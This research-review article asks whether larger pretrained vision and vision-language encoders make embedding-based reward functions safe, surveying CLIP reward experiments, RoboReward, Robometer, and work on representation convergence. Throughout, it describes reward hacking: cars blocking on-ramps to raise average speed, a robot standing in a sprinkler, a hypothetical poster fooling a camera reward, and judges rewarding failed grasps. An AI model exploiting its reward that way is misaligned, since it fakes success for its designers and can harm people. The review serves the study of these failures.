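# Do larger pretrained encoders make embedding-based objectives safe for more capable agents?

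## What is an embedding-based objective, and what would make it safe?

An embedding-based objective scores an agent by comparing vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A neural network turns the camera's view of the agent's surroundings into one vector. The same network, or another trained alongside it, turns a photograph or written description of the goal into a second vector, and the agent's score rises as the two get closer. This way, nobody has to define in code what counts as kneeling or as a straight rope. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) motivate this approach by noting that, for real tasks, writing a reward function by hand is often infeasible and learning one from human feedback is expensive.

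The intended objective is what the person setting the goal wants to happen in the world. The proxy objective is the score that stands in for it, which the agent tries to increase. People disagree about whether the gap between the two closes, or at least stops mattering, as the network grows.

### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a vector, called an embedding. Developers pretrain an encoder once on a very large dataset. People who build agents usually use it without changing its weights, in which case it is called a frozen encoder. The individual coordinates of an embedding need not mean anything a person could name. The useful information is in the distances and angles between embeddings, so pictures of similar things should have embeddings that are close together.

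CLIP is the best-known encoder that handles both images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space, so a program can compare a sentence with a photograph directly.

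Contrastive training uses batches of N images and their N captions. The program computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N × N grid of numbers. N of them belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. The program multiplies the grid by a learned scale factor, then converts each row into probabilities over the captions for one image and each column into probabilities over the images for one caption. The loss is high when the true partner has a low probability, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved a little over a billion comparisons.

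CLIP's developers first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but that scaled badly. They switched to the easier task of picking the right caption out of a batch. CLIP then matched ResNet-50, an older standard network, on the ImageNet classification benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 had learned from. But the task biases the image encoder towards whatever separates a picture's own caption from the 32,767 others in the batch, so differences that captions seldom mention presumably count for little.

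In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) train an image encoder without text. They argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so fine detail may never reach the embedding. They use two networks, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different crop of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student until its output agrees with the teacher's. Training also blanks out some patches of the student's image, and the student has to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so it needs no separate training. Oquab and colleagues trained on 142 million images, which they collected by searching 1.2 billion web images for ones that resembled existing curated datasets. Their largest model has 1.1 billion parameters. It produces one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch.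 The patch vectors preserve where things are in the image, which matters for a robot.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the DINO family to 7 billion parameters in *DINOv3*. In long training runs with models above about 300 million parameters, the quality of the patch embeddings declined after the early stages, and they had to add a new training phase, called Gram anchoring, to stop the decline. A larger encoder is therefore usually also trained on more data and with a changed recipe.

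### Setting a goal

When the goal is a text, the usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

R(s) = (g · z) / (‖g‖ ‖z‖)

Here z is the embedding of the camera image in state s, and g is the embedding of a text such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The dot product g · z multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. R is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rocamonde and colleagues use this formula with CLIP.

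When the goal is an image, designers measure a distance and ask the agent to make it small. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use the squared distance between DINOv2 embeddings:

C(s) = ‖z − g‖²

where g is now the embedding of a picture of the goal. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), whose encoder learned from video, has absolute differences in place of squares. Its embeddings are grids of 16 by 16 positions with 1,408 numbers at each, or 360,448 coordinates for one camera image. Two coordinates are enough to show how the formulas behave. Let the goal have the embedding (3, 4):

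| State | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Squared distance | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 20 | 6 |
| C | (6, 8) | 1.00 | 25 | 7 |

For state A the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A scores better than B on every measure. The measures disagree about C, which lies in exactly the goal's direction but twice as far out. C gets a perfect score on cosine similarity, which ignores length, but ranks last on both distances. (If the program first rescales every vector to length 1, the disagreement disappears, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2R.) A state D whose camera image has the embedding (3, 4) would get a perfect score on all the measures, whatever is happening in the scene, because the formulas use only the embeddings.

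### Where the score enters

Two kinds of agent use such scores. One is a policy, a function that maps the agent's current situation to an action, which reinforcement learning improves by trial and error. In Rocamonde and colleagues' set-up, the agent moves about in a simulator while the program stores the camera images. At intervals, the program passes a batch of them through CLIP's image encoder, computes their similarity to the goal text and uses the results as the reward for a standard learning algorithm. The score shapes the policy's weights during training, and the finished policy acts without it.

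The other kind of agent is a planner with a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, the prediction is an embedding. The planner uses the model to predict the outcomes of different action sequences and looks for one whose outcome scores well. On the robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*, the planner carried out only the first action, then took a new camera image and planned again. This kind of agent uses the score for every decision, and it scores predicted embeddings rather than embeddings of camera images. A plan can look good because the encoder has put a state in the wrong place in embedding space, or because the world model has predicted a state that won't occur.

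Optimization pressure is how strongly each agent optimizes the score. For a planner, it can be measured by the number of candidate plans the search considers. For a policy, it can be measured by the number of training steps or by how far training has moved the policy from where it started.

### What "better" can mean

Suppose researchers collect a few thousand images of a simulated robot, have people label the ones in which it is kneeling, and find that a large encoder's scores agree with the labels more closely than a small encoder's. The large encoder ranks typical states more accurately, but the labels may be little evidence of whether people want the highest-scoring state the agent can reach.

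Suppose a robot is meant to kneel, and a score ranks 9,999 out of 10,000 camera images correctly. In the remaining image, a poster of a kneeling robot fills the camera's view, and this image gets the highest score of all. The score is still almost flawless over the 10,000 images as a whole. A less capable agent that cannot get a poster will kneel, but an agent that can bring about any of the 10,000 states will choose the poster. The poster is a false positive, meaning a state that the proxy scores as success although nobody is kneeling.

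*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the same contrast. The definition starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving in the environment. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. There is no condition on states that the base policy never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy does.

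In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the intended reward is the negative of total commute time. Under normal driving, the two are correlated. When the researchers optimized for speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The intended reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380. Another of their test cases, a small gridworld, is closer to the problem with cameras. A robot must water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

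An embedding-based objective is safe for a given agent if the highest-scoring state the agent can reach is one that people want. Which states it can reach depends on how hard it optimizes, so an objective with the same frozen encoder can be safe under a weak search and unsafe under a strong one.

A stricter standard would require the proxy to be unhackable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the intended reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), this holds only if the proxy is a rescaled copy of the intended reward or one of the two reward functions is constant. No useful encoder could meet this standard, so it is little help in choosing between a small encoder and a large one.

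The severity of a failure also matters. A robot that kneels with a crooked back has failed, but one that wrecks the room to get its camera image right has done more harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and they define catastrophe using two reference points. The upper point is the best performance a policy can achieve with no information about the world or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The lower point is the result when a very capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no such information, such as an untrained network that maps images to numbers. That agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a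 threshold set between the two points. An incompetent agent could not cause an outcome as bad as the lower point.

### Two claims about scale

According to one view, larger encoders will solve most of the problem. Rocamonde and colleagues report that larger CLIP models make better reward functions. They attribute the failures they saw to known limits of current encoders, such as weak spatial reasoning, and expect more capable models to overcome most of them. False positives are mistakes, and better encoders make fewer of them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, the nonprofit with which Rocamonde was affiliated, sets out a more general form of this hope. Current systems fail on adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone has searched out to cause an error, partly because the systems are incompetent, and pretraining does make image classifiers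 harder to fool. Perhaps systems with a human-level understanding of their inputs would automatically be robust. The objective could then be imperfect, as long as it stayed robust to the agents optimizing it as they improved. Rocamonde and colleagues still leave robustness under optimization pressure to future work and call for independent monitoring of agents trained in this way.

The opposing view is that any fixed objective of this sort fails once the agent is capable enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world of limited resources in which a person cares about many attributes and the agent's objective omits some of them. It derives conditions under which optimizing such an objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Marklund and colleagues prove, under different conditions, that virtually any fixed objective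 that judges outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and that specifying a safe one would take an impractically large amount of information from the designer. They also prove that such an objective can still yield valuable outcomes if the agent's capability is capped at the right level. FAR.AI's essay expresses some hope but mostly supports the opposing view. It argues that an agent trained against a learned score has an incentive to exploit the score's errors, and that strong average performance has not so far brought strong worst-case performance. For example, an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it in 97% of games. The forum discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* includes a narrower diagnosis, that the problem is having an agent optimize a grader's output rather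 than planning as such. Designers who do this have to build a grader that holds up against every plan the agent can think of.

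## How strong is the evidence that larger encoders give better rewards?

In late 2023, two teams found that larger encoders produced more successful agents. Both teams rewarded agents with scores from CLIP-style encoders that they had not trained on the task. These experiments are old by the field's standards. Most recent work on robot rewards uses models that take in a video and generate a score as text, and size has a less consistent effect among those models.

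### Teaching a simulated humanoid to kneel

Rocamonde and colleagues ran their main experiment on a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They wrote one sentence for each of eight poses, keeping the first wording they tried, and used cosine similarity to that sentence as the reward. Each run lasted ten million simulator steps, in episodes of 100 steps. They picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four runs with different random seeds, then recorded 100 episodes. One author judged the recordings, counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it.

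| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg in this simulator because its feet are round, and a larger encoder would not change that. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and the team suspects that current CLIP models cannot tell such poses apart. A larger encoder might be able to. Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward was also a small test of the proxy, because this procedure would have picked a policy that scored very well without kneeling if training had produced one.

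The 100% success rate for kneeling depended on how the simulator looked. With the original colours and camera, the agent succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Realism also mattered in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. Agents failed with the default line drawing, but under most settings they succeeded every time once the hill and car looked more realistic. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's training on internet images, which leaves it unfamiliar with schematic drawings. This weakness may matter less for real robots, because their cameras supply realistic images.

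### The baseline prompt

Cosine similarity depends on everything in the image, including the floor and the lighting. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove some of this with goal-baseline regularization. The designer writes a second text that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot". The program rescales the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image to length 1, giving g, b and s. It draws the line L through b and g, moves s part of the way to the nearest point on that line, and scores the result by its distance from g:

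R(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

The number α sets how far s moves. At α = 0 it stays where it is, and the formula reduces to cosine similarity. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. An invented example in three dimensions, with g = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), shows what the projection does:

| Image embedding s | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
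| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The top two images have the same cosine similarity to the goal. The projection scores the second higher because the first is closer to the baseline, while the second differs from the goal only in a direction that neither text mentions. But at α = 1, the third image also outscores the first, even though it has nothing in common with either text. Full projection discards the information needed to identify an irrelevant image. The team knew that the line might not capture everything relevant, and treated α as a setting to tune.

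For the kneeling pose, some projection brought the reward closer to human labels at every encoder size and helped the small encoders most. The three poses that had failed still failed with projection, and the larger values of α made them worse. The success rates in the first table are without projection.

### Comparing four encoders

For the size comparison, the researchers trained agents to kneel using four different encoders, with two random seeds per encoder. One encoder, RN50, is a small model from OpenAI's original CLIP release. The other three are vision transformers (ViTs) from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and were trained on the public LAION-5B dataset.

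| Encoder, smallest to largest | Pretraining data | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| RN50 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-5B | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | LAION-5B | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | LAION-5B | 100% |

They also measured how far each encoder's reward was from human judgement, without training an agent. For this they used the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues had introduced in 2021:

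D = (1/√2) √(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two reward functions, after an adjustment that removes differences with no effect on which policy is best. When the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the adjustment subtracts a constant, so ρ is the ordinary correlation between the encoder's scores and labels of 1 for kneeling and 0 for not kneeling. D is 0 if the scores and labels agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

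Suppose half of the images show kneeling. The encoder gives these images an average score of 0.28 and the others an average of 0.24. The standard deviation of all the scores is 0.04. With yes-or-no labels, ρ equals the gap between the averages, times the standard deviation of the labels, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Here ρ = 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 0.5, so D = 0.707 × √0.5 = 0.5.

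In the experiment, D fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of encoder size. The success rate was 0% for every encoder except the largest, where it was 100%. So even where a reward's error is predictable, the encoder size at which an agent starts to learn from that reward may not be.

The correlation also depends on which images go into it. Rocamonde and colleagues took the training run with the highest reward under the largest encoder, ran every policy saved during that run, and pooled the camera images, which an author then labelled. The distance therefore measures how well each encoder sorts the states that one agent passed through while learning from ViT-bigG-14. An agent that learns from ViT-H-14 visits different states, and those it reached when it scored 0% may not be in the pool.

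EPIC distance is also an average, so a rare error like the poster hardly changes it. For example, adding one false positive that scores 0.40, well above the typical score for kneeling, to 10,000 images with the averages above raises D only from 0.5000 to 0.5003.

### A yes-or-no reward from competing goals

At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the similarity into a binary reward. Their program compares the camera image with the text of the current goal and with the texts of other goals, then converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

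p(l) = exp(z · g_l / τ) / Σₖ exp(z · gₖ / τ)

Here z is the embedding of the image, g_l is the embedding of the current goal's text, and the sum runs over all the listed goals. The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. If p(l) exceeds a threshold β, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the reward is 0.

Say there are three goals, τ is 0.01, and an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 to them. The probability of the first goal is 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about 0.95. A gap of 0.03 would barely affect a raw cosine reward, but here it produces a high probability. However, the probability depends only on the differences between the similarities. An image with similarities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04 gets a probability of 0.99, although it is less like all three goals than the first image. The method is therefore good at telling the listed goals apart,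 but gives less protection against states that resemble none of them.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent has to find an object, lift it, or put it next to another one. They also trained agents to open apps on an emulated Android phone. Both simulators can check whether the agent has reached the goal, so the researchers could measure true success without human raters. The agents never received the results of these checks during training.

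To compare encoders, the team scored a fixed set of recorded Playhouse episodes while varying β. Precision is the share of rewarded states in which the agent had reached the goal, and recall is the share of successes that earned the reward. The precision-recall curve improved as the encoders grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Agents trained with the larger encoders also earned higher true returns on goals held out for testing. On the phone, goals worded as a description of the finished state, such as a screenshot of the app, worked better than commands to open the app.

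The proxy reward ran somewhat above the true reward throughout, but the two rose together. Baumli and colleagues write that "within the training budget, we did not observe reward hacking", meaning that they did not see true reward fall while the proxy kept rising. This may not hold with longer training, which applies more optimization pressure. The binary reward also limited the pressure. Once p(l) has passed the threshold, the agent gains nothing by raising it further, so it has no reason to look for images that fit the text better than a real success does, although an accidental false positive still earns the full reward.

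### What the 2023 experiments can support

The two experiments are decent evidence that larger CLIP models give more accurate rewards on average. Different teams ran them in different environments, and DeepMind's result does not rely on human judgments of videos. The evidence that size alone is responsible is weaker. RN50 differs from the other three encoders in architecture and training data as well as size, and DeepMind's encoders come from two architectures, NFNet and Swin. Among the three OpenCLIP models, the success rate changes only between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, on one pose with two seeds.

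Rocamonde and colleagues had also used the kneeling pose to tune the learning algorithm's settings and test the new textures. They call their rating procedure very basic and possibly biased, and published videos so that others could judge. An author's bias seems unlikely to turn 0% into 100%, though it could shift a figure like the 64% for hands on hips.

A bigger limitation for safety is that neither agent had much opportunity to exploit its reward. The humanoid could move only its own body and had no objects to manipulate, so it could not, for example, try to raise its score by holding up a poster of a kneeling robot. Ten million steps of a standard algorithm will find a good pose in such a setting, but this only weakly tests whether people would want the highest-scoring state. The team suggested testing robustness "against optimization pressure" in future work.

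### Later results with similarity rewards

Direct replications of the size comparison are hard to find, because later researchers mostly changed the method. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is less optimistic than the work from 2023. It tested CLIP and a video version of CLIP in three games where the real reward is rare: Crafter (a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft), Montezuma's Revenge and a navigation task in Minigrid. Although the encoders were fine-tuned on recordings of expert play, agents with similarity rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring new situations.

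Huang and colleagues blame false positives. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for easy partial steps, such as moving in the right direction, and neglected the harder actions that were supposed to follow. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect false positives to do more damage than false negatives. A false positive makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, and the agent later has to redo the step. In this analysis, that raises the upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, while a missed reward leaves the bound unchanged. The proposed remedy includes a binary reward, much like DeepMind's. The experiments compare kinds of reward, so they don't show whether a larger encoder would have closed the gap, but they do show that the success with the humanoid doesn't automatically carry over to longer tasks.

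*Reward-Zero* (2026) still uses a small encoder, ViT-B/32, which is one of the smaller CLIP models. In a test of 18 forward steps in a task, its similarity score correctly rose on 13. The best alternatives, in which a vision-language model first described the image in words, were right on 12. That is no real difference in accuracy, but CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image and captioning took about 2 seconds, which matters a good deal when training involves millions of images.

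### General-purpose models as judges

Most of the newer work uses vision-language models that are language models with a vision encoder attached. They take in images and text and generate an answer, so a designer can show one a video of a robot and ask for a score instead of computing a cosine similarity. Results with these models are therefore indirect evidence about embedding-based objectives, but they test the wider idea that larger pretrained models make better rewards.

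*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model had to rate the robot's progress from 1 (nothing relevant happened) to 5 (task complete). Most of the source videos showed successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure when the instruction was changed to putting it on a shelf. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's rating and the label. If the five labels were equally common, rating every video 3 would give an error of 1.2.

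| Family | Models, smallest to largest | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B, 7B, 32B, 72B | 1.607, 1.172, 1.137, 0.991 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B, 8B, 30B | 1.032, 0.892, 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 0.990, 0.943, 0.902 |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, full model | 1.295, 0.691, 0.811 |

(B stands for billions of parameters. Google and OpenAI do not publish sizes, so their models appear in order of product tier.)

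Larger models do better in most rows, with diminishing returns. Qwen3-VL's error stops falling between 8 and 30 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini beats GPT-5, though the smaller model may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to help generate and check the labels before people verified them. Model generation matters as much as size, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL outperforms the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. But newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had errors of 0.901 and 0.887, both worse than GPT-5's. All these models date from 2025, and current ones may well score better.

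The error also varies widely between settings, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one Berkeley dataset, at 0.395, but an error of 1.394 on another. An agent that learns in only one of these settings is affected by the error in that setting rather than the average.

The size trend looks clearer in image generation, where a reward model scores pictures against a prompt. In *PromptEcho* (2026), training an image generator with a 32-billion-parameter reward model gave a net advantage of 26.8 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons, versus 18.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one. *RewardDance* (2025) also reports better results with larger reward models. It cites the greater variation in their scores during training as evidence that they are harder to hack. This evidence is indirect at best, since varied scores can still be wrong. Experiments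 with reward models for language models have tested hacking more directly.

### Training a model to be the reward

Much of the field now trains vision-language models specifically to judge robots. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 scored episodes. This cut the 8-billion-parameter model's error from 0.892 to 0.665, the best result on their benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter model's error fell from 1.032 to 0.845, lower than that of the 30-billion-parameter version without fine-tuning. The choice of training data had an even larger effect. Without the artificial failures, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rose to 1.450, worse than with no fine-tuning at all, presumably because a model trained mostly on successes learns to predict success.

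In similar work, some of these gains were limited. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to estimate task progress on an eleven-step scale from 0 to 1. The model's average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302, but it predicted the exact step only 13.9% of the time, up from 13.1%. The labels came from each frame's position in the video, a rough measure of progress, so a perfect score may not be attainable.

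Accuracy on recorded episodes does seem to help agents. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of a reward model and the success of the agent trained with it. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
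| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about the physical world, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped off the handle and the drawer stayed shut. It also gave full marks when the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of larger models losing their advantage in new surroundings. They filmed 976 robot attempts in scenes that none of the models had trained on, and checked whether each model ranked successes above partial successes and failures. They measured this with a Kendall correlation, where 1 means every pair is in the right order and 0 is no better than chance. RoboReward scored 0.50 with 4 billion parameters and 0.47 with 8 billion. In an appendix, they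 attribute the advantage of larger models on the RoboReward benchmark to the benchmark's five-point labels and its focus on the end of the video. Liang and colleagues were promoting a competing model and collected the test set themselves, but they had no obvious stake in which size of RoboReward scored higher.

Liang and colleagues' own model, Robometer, has 4 billion parameters and scored 0.64. They trained it on more than a million recordings, including many failures. The training covered both estimating progress and identifying which of two recordings did the task better, so the model could learn from failures even without a progress label. When they trained it on RoboReward's data alone, it still scored 0.55, which suggests that both the method and the additional data contributed.

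One of their comparisons is closer to the embedding-based objectives discussed earlier. They trained a 500-million-parameter network on top of frozen DINOv2 and text embeddings, using the same million recordings, and it scored 0.01. The network also did not use the pretrained language model that Robometer builds on, so this result does not prove that the embeddings lacked the necessary information. Still, a good general-purpose encoder and a lot of robot data were not enough for a good score.

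Trained reward models still produce false positives, and agents learn from them. *VLAW* (2026) found that a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model was too optimistic when it had to answer yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 removed many of the false positives in a check of 40 recordings. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model as the reward, and to 85% with Robometer. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Liang and colleagues expect Robometer to miss rare kinds of failure too, as well as problems that a camera cannot show until something falls, such as an unstable grip.

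## Do larger encoders come closer to human concepts?

The trend in the CLIP experiments is more likely to continue if something pushes larger encoders towards human judgements of similarity. The best candidate is convergence, the idea that encoders trained on enough data should end up with roughly the same categories as people, because the world has a structure that any good predictor has to learn and people have learned it too. If this is right, a situation whose embedding is close to the goal's would be one that people would call similar to the goal.

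### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. The photographs and sentences that networks are trained on correspond to the shadows.

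Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger networks with broader training should develop more similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this bias gets stronger with size.

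They also work out an idealized case. A contrastive learner has to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best possible learner has embeddings whose dot product is

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together and c is a constant. If photographs and sentences both recorded every event without loss, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Real photographs and captions lose information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only without loss. The formula also suggests a problem for goals. It puts things close together when they often occur together, as cups and saucers do, but a robot told to fetch a cup has not succeeded if it brings a saucer.

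To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues take a set of images and find each image's k nearest neighbours in each network's embedding space. The score is the average share of neighbours that two networks have in common. For language models, they use the images' captions. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike. Better language models also had higher scores with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 image-caption pairs, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, where chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the networks.

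### How much of the convergence is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways that network size alone can raise similarity scores. Wider networks produce vectors with more dimensions, which look more alike by chance on some measures. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which images, redid the whole calculation each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

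Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once. The correction reduced its correlation with language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks still didn't agree on the distances between neighbours, so the team concluded that they converge on which things are near each other but not on how near.

Two papers from later in 2026 disagree about how much of the structure converges. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the samples into a tree of minimum total length and found that more capable models share more of its links. The trend flattened as they required link lengths to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the shared links join a sample to its nearest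 neighbour, so the tree adds little to a nearest-neighbour comparison. They also show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. With the layer fixed and the original preprocessing, corrected CKA still rose with language-model size, so convergence on distances remains an open question.

If encoders agree on neighbours but not on distances, the effect depends on the agent. A planner that picks the single best predicted outcome uses only the order of the distances to the goal. A policy that adds up rewards over many steps also depends on the sizes of those distances, so the disagreement could affect it more.

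Making an encoder larger doesn't always make it more similar to encoders from other families. *DINOv3*'s smaller models learned by imitating its 7-billion-parameter model. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) compared them on telescope images of galaxies. On images from the James Webb telescope, neighbour overlap with the large model rose from 27.8% at 21 million parameters to 31.3% at 86 million, while average overlap with models from other families fell from 23.0% to 22.4%. In those other families, overlap rose with performance. Some similarity between models also doesn't come from training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 after training.

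### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes a related argument about natural abstractions, which are concepts that any predictor with limited computing power has to use because it can't simulate everything in detail. If human values are such a concept, a network that is good enough at predicting events on Earth will represent them without being trained specifically to do so. Further training on feedback about what people want might then pick out this existing concept. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of producing aligned AI, but thought it was arguably more likely to work than many elaborate proposals.

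He later defended a narrower claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, whether or not human values are. This covers much of what an embedding-based objective needs, since kneeling, ropes and drawers are ordinary concepts. But it doesn't cover everything people leave unsaid. Someone who asks a robot to kneel also wants the furniture left intact, and deciding what counts as damage would again depend on human values.

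### Agreement with people

Two encoders can agree perfectly with each other and both differ from people. Suppose both place a poster of a kneeling robot next to a real kneeling robot. Their neighbour overlap is 1, and either one could reward an agent for showing it the poster. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy, which is that correlations alone don't determine whether an internal state represents a kneeling robot or "a kneeling robot or a picture of one". Encoders trained on similar web images may well share such confusions.

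Huh and colleagues calculated which colours tend to occur together in photographs and, separately, in text. Both calculations roughly recovered the layout of colours in human perception. This is some evidence of similarity to people, but colour has only a few dimensions, and people largely agree about it.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested a much wider range of concepts, using THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. In an earlier study, 5,301 people had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out, giving 1.46 million answers. For a network, the two pictures with the highest cosine similarity are paired, and the third counts as its answer. Guessing would match people's answers 33.3% of the time, and the maximum is about 67.2% because people often disagree with each other.

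| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Match with people, raw similarity | Match after a linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14, trained on 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

AlexNet is a small, old network and by far the worst of the four at classification, yet its raw similarities match people's better than CLIP's do. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and raw agreement with people was only 0.099. Among the ImageNet models, parameter count had no relationship with agreement. Among the models trained on images and text, higher accuracy was associated with lower agreement.

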